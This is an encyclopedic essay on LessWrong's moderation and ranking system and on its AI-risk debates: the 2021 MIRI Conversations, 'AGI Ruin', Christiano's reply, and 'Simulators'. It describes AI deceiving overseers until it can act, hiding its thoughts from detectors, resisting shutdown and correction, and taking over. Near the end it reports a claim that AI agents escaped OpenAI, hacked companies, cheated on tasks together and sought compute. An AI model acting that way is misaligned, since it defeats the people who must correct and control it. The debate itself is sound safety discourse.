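# LessWrong as a venue for writing on AI risk since 2017

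## How LessWrong decides which posts readers see

LessWrong is an online forum and group blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI risk nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started it in 2009. It grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in 2006. According to LessWrong's FAQ, early readers came for the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of near-daily posts on why people hold false beliefs and how they might hold fewer. Many of those readers also became interested in AI through him, and the site has covered both subjects ever since.

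Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another of the site's main writers, moved most of his work to his own blog. By 2015, activity on LessWrong had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to the EA Forum, a forum for the effective altruism movement. A full-time team under Oliver Habryka relaunched the site on new software in late 2017. One aim was to let newcomers learn from public writing about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. Researchers had shared much of what they knew about it in private conversation. In 2018 the team opened the Alignment Forum, a companion site with restricted membership for technical alignment posts, all of which also appear on LessWrong. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. It is a Berkeley nonprofit and still runs both sites.

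Anyone can open a LessWrong account and write about nearly anything. Who then sees the post depends on readers' votes and moderators' decisions at several stages over a year or more. Bensinger and Howe's *The Problem*, posted on 5 August 2025, went through most of these stages. Rob Bensinger wrote most of it for MIRI, and Mitchell Howe contributed throughout. They argue that artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in every field, would most likely cause human extinction if researchers built it with anything like current methods, and they call for a worldwide halt to progress towards it.

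### From first post to homepage

A moderator reviews a newcomer's first post or comment and can reject it. Rejected pieces go to a separate section. In LessWrong's guide for new users, the lead moderator calls the site "a pretty particular place" and hopes that people it does not suit will still have a good visit. A policy on text written with language models, in place since 2025, also affects this review. None of this applied to *The Problem*, since Bensinger was not a newcomer. He was one of the nine moderators listed in LessWrong's guidelines for the relaunch.

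Each post and comment has a karma score, the running total of readers' up and down votes. Ruby Bloom, the moderator who wrote the FAQ, asks people to treat an upvote as "I want to see more of this", not "this is true". Comments have had a separate vote for agreement since 2022. A user's own karma is the sum of what their posts and comments have earned, and the more they have, the more their votes count. Ordinary votes have been capped at two points since February 2020, but a strong vote, cast by holding the button down, can carry more. To order the homepage list, the team borrowed a formula from Hacker News, a technology forum, that divides a post's score by a power of its age. An old post therefore needs a much higher score than a new one to hold the same place, and a post that starts slowly may sink before many people have opened it.

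Some writers resent how quickly readers judge posts. LessWrong user Drake Morrison complains that readers can dismiss hours of an author's work after a "10-second vibe check". Only 364 of the 4,244 posts from 2024 reached 100 karma, according to *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, a post about betting on the site's annual review. By February 2026, *The Problem* had 324 karma, which put it about fortieth in LessWrong's ranking of the posts of 2025. It also had 217 comments, and only two of the fifty top-scoring posts had more.

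While readers vote on a post, a moderator classes it as either a frontpage post or a personal blogpost. Frontpage posts appear in the default homepage list. Personal blogposts appear on the author's page and in the full archive, but are in the homepage list only if the reader ticks a box. Bloom gives three conditions for the frontpage: a post should be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, it should be "timeless, i.e. not about recent events", and it should try "to explain not persuade". Posts on divisive political subjects mostly fail these conditions, as do discussions of the community around the site. News about organisations, such as a fundraiser or a change of staff, is also classed as personal, though the team sometimes exempts its own announcements.

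*The Problem* became a frontpage post. It clearly meets the conditions of relevance and timelessness. A strict reader might doubt that it meets the last condition, because it ends by asking governments to ban a technology, and one of the people who worked on it called it an "opening argument" in the comments. The decision suggests that moderators judge this condition by whether a post gives reasons that readers can check, and do not object if those reasons lead to a demand.

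### Curation and the annual review

Moderators pick about three frontpage posts a week to curate. A curated post gets a star and a place at the top of the homepage. It is also narrated for a podcast and emailed to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, over half of whom typically open the message. This is a large audience for a technical essay about AI, and one moderator's recommendation can determine whether a post reaches it.

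The moderator who curated MIRI's *The Problem* called it "one of the best attempts I've seen" at a concise summary of the danger, but conceded in the same note that a critic was right about one of its claims. Bensinger and Howe had written that as soon as AI can do a task at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outstrips any human. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies how to safely use AI systems that can't be trusted, replied that this was false of chess, mathematics, essay writing and code. In the comments, a defender of the essay admitted that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic" and said that Go programs could play in 2009 and took about eight years to surpass every human, while chess programs took about forty.

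This disagreement is about more than tone. If AI systems roughly as good as human experts existed for several years before anything much stronger, researchers could study them for signs of misbehaviour and use them for alignment work, and the world would have had a clear warning. One critic who expects such a period put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction, without an aggressive response from governments, above 90%. Another participant on MIRI's side replied that a brief introduction cannot cover every rival forecast, and that the essay's conclusion holds whether progress is fast or slow. So the post went out to the mailing list with a known overstatement on a point that divides MIRI from its closest allies.

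The annual review exists because karma measures what pleases people in the first few days. The team's notice on posts awaiting review, such as *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, includes the line "Hopefully, the review is better than karma at judging enduring value." A post becomes eligible once it is a year old. Users nominate candidates, review them and then vote, and the top fifty or so get a prominent place on the site. The reviews can be personal. One reviewer of a dialogue on how soon transformative AI might arrive thought most of its considerations still held up, and reported having since moved about halfway from one speaker's forecast to another's. Lightcone has printed essays from the early reviews as sets of small books, beginning with *A Map That Reflects the Territory* for the posts of 2018.

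Voting in the review is quadratic. Each voter has a limited number of points, and a vote twice as strong uses about four times as many. This encourages people to spread their votes over the posts they have opinions on. But a user pointed out to the moderators that someone who cares only about one kind of post can give +1 to all of those and −1 to everything else, which creates a two-point gap between the groups while using as few points as possible. The most obvious split is between posts about AI and posts about everything else. The user wanted separate rankings, and added that many of the AI posts were too technical for them to judge. A moderator replied that some separation was likely, and that if AI filled most of the fifty places, the team might look further down the list for other posts, though probably not past the seventy-fifth.

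Readers can see a forecast of the outcome without waiting a year. When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on it at Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, and the post then displays the market's estimate of its chance of making the top fifty. Every market opens at 14%, about the rate implied by fifty places among 364 qualifying posts. *The Problem*, well above the 100-karma threshold, got such a forecast. Many of these markets never attract a bet, so readers of those posts see only the opening rate. Where people have bet, their estimates can differ widely from what karma would suggest. In Manifold's *Markets by Less Wrong*, as of June 2026, "The Rise of Parasitic AI", with 717 points, had a 91% chance, while a post of endorsements for a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, with 488 points, had 4%. A personal essay with 324 points, the same as *The Problem*,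 had 9%.

The review of posts from 2024 was due to finish in February 2026, according to the rules of the prediction market *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*. On the same schedule, the result for *The Problem* should come in early 2027.

### The dispute over moderators' discretion

In its guidelines for the relaunch, LessWrong's team argued that votes alone shouldn't decide which posts readers see, because when thousands of people vote, no single voter has much reason to think hard about a vote or about where the site is heading. The team likened karma to fast, intuitive thinking and the moderators to slow, deliberate thinking, which can plan around the intuitive kind.

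There is a separate case for keeping social matters off the homepage. A moderator made it in *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, after moving a post about the community back to its author's personal blog and meeting some confusion and pushback. The move "isn't at all a question of quality", the moderator wrote, comparing the homepage to physics journals, which would be worse if they also carried physicists' quarrels. The moderator argued that people drift towards social material anyway, so without a rule against it, it would make up most of the site. The moderator suggested that the author write up the general model of status in communities for the frontpage and apply it to LessWrong in a personal post. Another defender of the rule worried about prestige, writing that comments by staff of MIRI, Redwood and Lightcone itself "seem to me to gain momentum solely from who wrote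 them" and that organisational news on the homepage would make the problem worse.

Moderators have not applied the rules evenly, and they admit it. During the covid-19 pandemic they put Zvi Mowshowitz's posts about it on the frontpage, including the political asides. "They do pretty clearly violate our frontpage guidelines," one moderator wrote, even after talks in which Mowshowitz had toned down the most obvious parts. Moderators made the exception because writing the posts neutrally would have been perhaps ten times harder for Mowshowitz, and because readers had complained of missing them when they stayed off the homepage. A user objected to rules that bind "everybody except the gold-star club members". The moderator shared the discomfort and suggested that the site stop hiding personal blogposts and instead subtract 50 karma from them in the ranking, so that anyone whose posts reliably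 drew 75 or more would reach every reader. Mowshowitz's later newsletters on AI did stay off the frontpage, and the defender of the rule who worried about prestige also worried that this made them too hard to find.

The moderators did not always agree on the rule for the frontpage. In a discussion of a post that touched on politics, the moderator Raemon favoured keeping such subjects off the frontpage but said this was a minority view. Habryka and Bloom leaned towards allowing them if they were timeless, which Raemon took to mean that the question would still matter in a decade. Bloom acknowledges in the FAQ that the site has no up-to-date statement of moderation policy and that the team works by case law, deciding each situation as it comes up and then writing out its reasons.

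*The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* argues that the site has too much AI content and that moderators often wrongly put it on the frontpage, since posts about particular developments are not timeless. As evidence, it says such posts do poorly in the annual review, an opinion the author backs with bets. The review is a fair test of timelessness, but the post gives examples and no tally.

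This doesn't affect the argument for keeping feuds and news off the homepage, but it does mean that placement there depends on more than the written criteria. An established author with a devoted readership got room that a newcomer with a similar post probably would not have had.

### Compared with peer review

An academic journal's editor usually sends a manuscript to two or three specialist referees, who check the methods, the evidence and the handling of earlier work. The editor can withhold publication until the authors fix the problems the referees find. The process is slow, referees rarely repeat an experiment, and their reports mostly stay private. Editors do not normally reassess a year later whether the paper was worth publishing.

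LessWrong has that later check but lacks the earlier one, since nobody has to read an established user's post before it appears. The team began offering feedback and proofreading on drafts in 2021, according to LessWrong's *Site Meta* page, but an author could ignore it. The frontpage decision is based on a post's subject and manner, and karma measures how much readers want to see it. The nearest thing to a vote of specialists is the separate karma that Alignment Forum members can give to posts on that forum, which LessWrong displays beside its own score.

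Readers test arguments on LessWrong in the comment section, where people who work on the question full time scrutinized *The Problem* more closely than many referees would have. The moderator agreed that a claim was overstated but promoted the essay and stated the reservation underneath it. A journal editor who agreed would ordinarily have asked for a correction first. However, this scrutiny is voluntary, and authors have some control over it. Unlike authors under review at a journal, a user with more than 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own frontpage posts.

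Journals also try to manage conflicts of interest by requiring disclosure and sometimes by hiding authors' names from referees, whereas LessWrong shows names to every voter. *The Problem* came from MIRI, which the FAQ lists as the legal party to the site's terms of use, and its main author had once been a moderator. There is no evidence that these ties decided the curation, but the site does not require anyone to check for such conflicts. Critics who want more space than a comment allows must write their own post and attract readers to it. Eight days after *The Problem* appeared, a user posted a rebuttal, "MIRI's 'The Problem' hinges on diagnostic dilution", which received 21 points.

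## The 2021 MIRI Conversations and "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities"

Critics of *The Problem* said that roughly human-level AI would exist for years before anything much stronger. This continued a long argument on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers had tried twice to put on the public record. They first did so in a series of chat logs that began to appear in November 2021. The second attempt consisted of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which Yudkowsky posted on 5 June 2022, and the replies to it.

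### The chat logs

Between September and November 2021, Yudkowsky argued with less pessimistic colleagues on the chat service Discord, often with Nate Soares of MIRI present. He talked mostly with Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn, Beth Barnes and Rohin Shah joined parts of the discussion. Bensinger collected the conversations and some related essays in *2021 MIRI Conversations*, a series of fifteen posts that ends with an open question session for readers.

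MIRI calls the transcripts "deliberately highly unedited and raw". Yudkowsky conceded afterwards that he had come with prepared answers to objections Ngo had not made, which made him look evasive. He also asked readers not to report anything he said as his "main" argument, because he had tailored each answer to the person asking. Shah drafted a newsletter summary that described one of these answers as the main argument, and Yudkowsky objected by email. Shah agreed to change the wording and asked what the main argument was, if there was one.

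### Whether useful AI must be dangerous

Ngo hoped that AI systems would do most of the alignment work themselves. Yudkowsky predicted that once AGI (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) is possible, a few projects will have it for three months to two years before so many others do that one of them destroys the world. In that time, he argued, somebody has to use an AGI to stop the rest, which he called a "pivotal act". His usual example was a swarm of tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip AI runs on. He meant it to indicate how much power the job would take and said he did not plan to do it.

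Ngo suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which an AI makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought a system might far surpass people at intellectual problems without wanting anything in the outside world. For example, an AI trained only to prove theorems could become superhuman at proofs and still have no goals beyond them. He took some encouragement from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could reason a little but hardly behaved like an agent. "Simulators" later developed this observation into a theory.

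Yudkowsky thought Ngo was separating abilities that come together. He argued that to solve a very hard problem, a system has to search through possible courses of action for those that lead to the wanted result. He called this "consequentialism" and thought the same machinery would serve for a scientific discovery or a coup. He compared separating the two to building a system that is excellent at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones, which nobody can do. Soares compared such a system to a laser that must hit a distant target through fog and mirrors, and so needs ways to refocus and redirect itself. In his comparison, people who try to shut an AI down or change its aim are obstacles to its plan, just as fog and mirrors are to the laser.

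Yudkowsky conceded that if a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory, would somehow save the world, a shallow system with an enormous memory and a deep search might produce it safely, though he wasn't sure. But he denied that alignment research was similar, because it requires an AI to think about AI code and human psychology. Ngo replied that evolution had optimised human brains very little for science and a good deal for things like taking over a tribe, so an AI with Einstein's scientific ability should be easier to build than one with equal talent for seizing power. Yudkowsky accepted this in "a certain broad sense", but said that Ngo would overestimate the gap until he understood what the two abilities have in common. He said he had not had much luck explaining that to people.

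The discussion stalled roughly at the question of how to test Yudkowsky's idea. Ngo wanted successful advance predictions, as evidence that consequentialism was a precise concept rather than an evocative metaphor. Without them, he said, he was like someone hearing the financier George Soros say that an event confirms his theory of reflexivity. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong test because his idea was closer to probability theory or calculus than to Newton's theory of gravity, and nobody judges calculus by whether it leads to the discovery of a planet. But anyone can learn calculus from a textbook and check how it applies to a planet's motion, whereas Yudkowsky was asking Ngo to trust an abstraction that Yudkowsky could not yet write down in full. Ngo had the better argument here because Yudkowsky had not made his case, though Yudkowsky could still be right.

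Shah wished they had spent more time on whether limited AI could do alignment research better than people. He expected AI's methods to become less shallow gradually, leaving a useful period before the dangerous kind of planning arrived. Yudkowsky replied that such a system is dangerous because of the work it does, however narrowly one builds it, and that asking for a safe one is like asking for "nonwet water".

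### Gradual or abrupt progress, and a bet on mathematics

Shah's useful period exists only if progress is gradual, and Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether it would be. In MIRI's summary, Christiano held that systems like GPT-3 were already essentially AGI technology, and that developers would scale them up over the coming decades with steadily growing effects. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, and put the chance of a faster one at around 30%. Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, that it would probably arrive by surprise, and that it would then very quickly become able to save or destroy the world.

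One reader of these logs couldn't see why it mattered whether progress was gradual, since both men thought alignment was hard. But gradual progress would give warning and time for research, and it would also let several cautious projects stay ahead of the reckless ones without any single decisive act.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano offered a 25% chance of four straight years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could have won that bet early only if the end of the world was already in sight. They did find one disagreement that could be settled soon, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve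 the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

Christiano proposed scoring the result in bits, using the ratio of the probabilities the two had given to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit, because he had given that outcome 16% and Christiano 8% (log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1). If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

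On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. Willison (2025) quotes the test conditions in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*: two exam sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Google reached the same score, five problems out of six, which was just enough for gold. The deadline for the prediction caused some confusion because Christiano and Yudkowsky had both at times said "the end of 2025". On the Manifold page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that he had meant a gold by an AI built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

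Yudkowsky won his bit, which under the scoring rule means that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give him twice the weight. When a commenter called this far too strong, Christiano moved the claim to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the contest. Both had considered a gold unlikely, though another commenter had said at the time that most people in deep learning would put the chance above 16%.

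The result is also better evidence about how soon transformative AI will arrive than about how smoothly, which was the subject of the dispute. Christiano had written in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which is a large change. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth, which neither system solved, was much harder than anything AI had solved by then. A specialised Google system had solved four problems the year before. This looks like the steady improvement Christiano expected, though it came faster than he expected.

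### A list of lethalities

On 1 April 2022, between the last chat logs and "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. He opened it by saying that humanity plainly "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In "AGI Ruin" he gives the reasons for this despair. He explains at the top that he had failed several times to write a well-organised version. He says that each reader has a different idea of why AGI would be survivable and wants that idea answered first, and that some get loudly upset if it isn't. He therefore gave up and published "a poorly organized list of individual rants", which seemed to him marginally more dignified than publishing nothing.

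It has forty-three numbered points, after three preliminary ones numbered −3 to −1. Points 1 to 9 explain why the problem is lethal and nobody can avoid it. Points 10 to 36 are about the technical difficulties, and the last seven are about the failings of the field. Its argument can be put in four premises:

1. There is no second try. Chips and know-how spread, so if careful projects hold back, careless ones will catch up. Sooner or later somebody runs an AI that is able to kill everyone, and if it is misaligned that first time, nobody is left to fix the mistake.
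2. Training does not carry over to dangerous settings. Developers can only correct an AI's behaviour where errors are survivable. The good behaviour must then hold in conditions where the AI has new options, such as escaping or overpowering its operators, and a fast gain in ability may break many safeguards at once.
3. The goals inside an AI differ from the target of its training. Natural selection optimised humans for leaving descendants, and humans invented contraception. Reality corrects a mind's false beliefs, but nothing comparable corrects its goals, so its abilities extend to new situations further than its alignment does.
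4. The field cannot check its results. Researchers can't read an AI's thoughts well enough to know what it is planning, an AI smart enough to deceive them can behave well until it no longer needs to, and training against a detector of bad thoughts also teaches it to hide them.

If all four hold, the first AI able to kill everyone will probably do so. Yudkowsky says practically all of the lethality comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He would expect people to solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. His standard for success is also very low, since he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

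Other users tidied up Yudkowsky's list. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* reorders its points under plain headings. One commenter, who was rewriting it for officials and executives, wanted to cut the section on pivotal acts as "wildly inappropriate" for that audience. The summary's author thought the idea was too important to drop, but removed the example of burning GPUs.

### How the premises held up

Christiano replied later that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements. He mostly states the disagreements without arguing for them. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps in an abrupt "coup", and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of iteration.

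In August eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated their agreement with each point on the list. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) presents their ratings and comments without names. All eight had read the original, but some rated one- or two-sentence summaries of the points. Eight people from one team are a small sample. The poll's organisers also point out that respondents often accepted a statement but doubted that its implications were so severe, and a single score could not show both.

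They agreed most with nine of the points, including that AI can exceed human ability, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training on a target does not produce an AI that pursues it, and that accepting correction conflicts with consequentialist reasoning. They disagreed most with four: that a pivotal act is necessary, that researchers confuse two different approaches to alignment, that nobody can be taught to notice lethal difficulties, and that a surviving world would already have a plan. The team therefore accepted much of the third premise but still thought the difficulties might be surmountable.

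On the first premise, Christiano accepts that the first critical try has to succeed, but he rejects the idea that researchers can learn nothing useful before it, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He argues that researchers can build small models of deception and other failures and find out what works on them. Two of the DeepMind respondents mostly agreed with Yudkowsky's point about the critical try but called it misleading, citing Christiano's objection. Christiano worries that companies can make valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem much worse for institutions but not much worse for science.

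He also dislikes pivotal acts, because a laboratory powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He argues that aligned AI can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the risk convincingly, and that no single step has to be decisive.

Gradual progress would weaken the second premise most. Christiano sees no big leap from safe to dangerous conditions in any foreseeable way of building AI, because developers will keep training their systems as the systems improve. He also does not expect an AI to conceal its abilities for long, since training selects for impressive results. He argues that before any AI can build nanotechnology, another will have done something slightly less impressive. The DeepMind team was split on whether many problems appear only above some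 threshold of intelligence.

Christiano challenges the third premise by offering animal breeding as a better analogy than natural selection. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably have both traits across the whole range of current human behaviour, though the method might fail far above it. This is a fair point about evolution, but it does not refute most of the premise, since Christiano himself agrees that, past some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive would behave well in training to preserve its influence.

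He is more confident about the fourth. He argues that in nearly every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one, so people might safely use alignment work that they could not have produced. He also considers Yudkowsky's pessimism about reading the inner workings of AI unreasonable, given how little Yudkowsky knows of current research on it.

In the comments, Ngo suggested that Yudkowsky's trouble in explaining his ideas was evidence against his level of confidence. Another commenter had written a private list of disagreements and was pleased to find how much of it matched the list by Christiano, a well-known critic. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky replied, and asked whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did. If so, the earlier silence on the site was poor evidence of what its readers believed.

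### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky had answered some of this before Christiano wrote it. In point 13 of the list, he grants that producing dangerous behaviour early, in the laboratory, could help. But researchers would have to foresee all the problems that matter and produce them ahead of time, and their solutions would have to keep working in a much smarter system, which he thought sounded "possibly kinda hard". Christiano's gradual training does not remove the difficulty, because at some point the AI still gets its first real chance to defeat its makers.

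In the conversation with Shah, Yudkowsky complained more generally that optimists stay abstract. He said they imagine their helpful AI handing over complete recipes for nanotechnology when asked how powerful it will be, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. Neither picture is wrong, but they describe different systems. A good test for any proposal to use AI for alignment research is therefore whether the same system would be both capable enough and safe. Christiano's list, which mostly omits its arguments, doesn't fully pass. It says the system would suggest ideas, find the problems in them and propose repairs, at first in a small way, but it doesn't show that a system able to do this well enough to matter would still be safe.

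Christiano's criticism of Yudkowsky's certainty is harder to answer. "AGI Ruin" makes a strong case that current methods give no assurance of safety, but a much weaker case that they will almost surely fail. MIRI tried and failed to design an agent that would let itself be shut down, but Christiano considers this little evidence that nobody can, because so few people have worked on the problem.

The DeepMind team named as a crux whether AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes good at deception. In a later comment on the survey, the organiser judged that deception was "a bit behind" so far, and that language models were surprisingly unlike consequentialists for their level of ability. The organiser had hoped that other groups would repeat the survey, but none seems to have done so.

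### From the list to a book

Both "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply ranked in the top fifty in the annual review of posts from 2022. One reviewer of the reply divided the field into "Poets", with Yudkowsky as a somewhat atypical example, and "Prosers", who include Christiano and most people in industry safety teams. Readers were still discussing the list in April 2026, when a reassessment of it received more than 150 points.

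Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their case for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose publication MIRI (2025) announced that September. They could not assume, as Yudkowsky had in the list, that readers already knew why a very intelligent AI might have any goal at all and why it would seek power. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* quotes the book's central claim, that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

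The main change is in what Yudkowsky wants people to do. During the Conversations, he predicted that governments would not competently engage with AI at all. In 2022 he wrote that an agreement among the big developers would only buy time unless the whole world completely stopped progress in both hardware and software. The book asks governments for a global shutdown, an exception he had mentioned only in passing in 2022. His view of the technical problem changed far less, and reviewers noticed. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier writes that both authors are "persistently unable to update their priors". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who say that critics accuse their work of endangering the world, call the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom but say it offers too little evidence.

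*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective posted to LessWrong a year after the book's publication, had 526 karma at the time of writing. It reports that the book became an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress. It also says that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. According to the retrospective, the agents cheated on tasks in coordinated groups and sought out computing resources.

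These events give each side of the old dispute some support. AI systems misbehaved seriously while they were still too weak to kill anyone, and people could investigate afterwards, as Christiano had said they would. But a leading developer had failed to prevent the misbehavior, and the authors say that OpenAI was slow to disclose it. Soares has not become more hopeful. He told Fortune that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade, and *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he sees a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left.

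## "Simulators" and the debate over what language models are

In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky pictured a dangerous AI as a system pursuing its own goal. GPT-3 did not look much like one, as Ngo had pointed out during the Conversations. On 2 September 2022, three months after "AGI Ruin", the pseudonymous writer janus posted "Simulators", a long essay about what kind of thing GPT-3 was instead. janus worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and had spent many hours writing with GPT-3, sometimes continuing a single text for hundreds of pages.

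"Simulators" appeared about three months before ChatGPT. GPT-3 might answer a question, but it might also produce more questions or continue a story in which someone had asked it. janus wanted a vocabulary for such systems and hoped the systems would use it too. The essay's stated purpose is to put the ideas into words "so GPT can reference them".

### What janus proposed

Earlier writers on AI risk, especially the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had sorted possible AIs into a few types. An agent acts to achieve a goal, an oracle tries to give true answers, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a tool does one specific job. janus argued that a model trained only to predict text is none of these. It will argue for either side of a question, so it has no single goal. It will repeat a popular mistake if the preceding text suggests an author who would make it, so it isn't an oracle.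 It may elaborate on a command instead of carrying it out. People can use it as a tool, but its developers didn't train it for any particular job.

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. To produce new text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Repeating these steps can produce a story or an argument between several people.

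janus called the model a simulator and each character or thing that appears in its text a simulacrum. The model is like the laws of physics, and the simulacra are like the objects that obey them. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics don't know the material, though they governed every movement of the pen.

A model can portray goals without having them. The same model can write both the hero and the villain of a story, and can write either one failing. It also never generates text while being trained to predict text, so it gets no reward for steering a conversation towards something easier to predict. janus concluded that a predictor can portray agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. This does not guarantee safety, since a working plan written for a simulated villain is as dangerous as the same plan from any other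 source.

janus quotes a user who got the right answer from GPT-3 by telling it to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". Scott Alexander retells the story on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a poor answer to the plain question first. Some invented numbers show why the second prompt helps. Suppose that after the plain question the model gives a 20% chance that the next words come from an expert, who would be right 90% of the time, and an 80% chance that they come from someone who would be right 30% of the time. It will then answer correctly 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the new prompt raises the expert's share to 80%, the figure becomes 78%, although the model knows exactly what it knew before. janus therefore warned that a low test score may only show that the tester prompted for the wrong character, and that researchers could badly underestimate what a model can do.

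### The critics

A moderator curated "Simulators" and said they felt less confused about language models after reading it. Habryka, who leads the site's team, later wrote in a review that its core thesis was wrong and that he had seen many people draw confident false conclusions from it.

Habryka relied on Yudkowsky's argument about hashes, which are codes that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can practically turn back into it. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by its original text. The page's author computed each hash from the text, but a model that reads the page in order sees the hash first. To predict the text, the model would have to break the code, and imitating the author would not help. Habryka thought that GPT-4 likewise does a lot of plain problem-solving that doesn't correspond to simulating whoever wrote the text.

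Zack M. Davis replied that Habryka had missed the point. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably don't work by running a simulation forward in time, and allowed that janus might have chosen a better word. But he argued that Bostrom's categories left out the systems that now looked closest to AGI, and that "Simulators" had pointed this out. He said the surprise was that developers could copy intelligence from data by fitting a curve to the internet, which would have sounded absurd in 2014.

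Habryka answered that without the idea of stepping through time, most of the essay's sentences stop making sense. Another commenter offered a reading that keeps the steps, in which the simulated world is the text itself and the model has learned the rules by which text continues. Habryka objected that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, would then count as a simulator too, so the term would have no predictive value. The commenter pointed out that nobody can give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue playing like him. This is a good answer because it identifies something that a model trained to predict can do and a model trained to win cannot. It also supports a smaller claim than many readers took from the essay, which uses the word "physics" 47 times by one commenter's count.

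One of the essay's factual claims was wrong. To show that a predictor can surpass the examples it learns from, janus claimed that a system called the Decision Transformer had matched the best results in its field after training on random behaviour. A researcher who had run such experiments replied that the system performed only 4% as well with random data as with expert data.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also criticised *The Problem*, preferred the word "predictor". In *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, he first argues that a model spreads probability over everyone who might have written the text, as in the sum above, rather than simulating one particular author. When he gave a model the opening of a news story in which Senator John McCain tends bar at a seedy nightclub, it assigned a probability of about 90% to the story coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, but it had little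 basis for choosing which of the paper's writers to imitate.

Greenblatt's second argument is that a good predictor can be a terrible simulator. Suppose a language model gives a 1% probability at every step to a token that never occurs in real text, and 100% once that token has appeared. Its average penalty rises by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. But the chance that a generated text of 1,000 tokens contains the false token is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.996%, and once it appears it repeats to the end of the text. Only a perfect predictor is sure to be a faithful simulator, and no real model is perfect. Greenblatt did not think that his arguments settled the matter, and in the comments he apologised for making "such a narrow pedantic point". A defender replied that "predictor" is confusing too, because it leads people to ask whether the model is an agent that wants to predict well.

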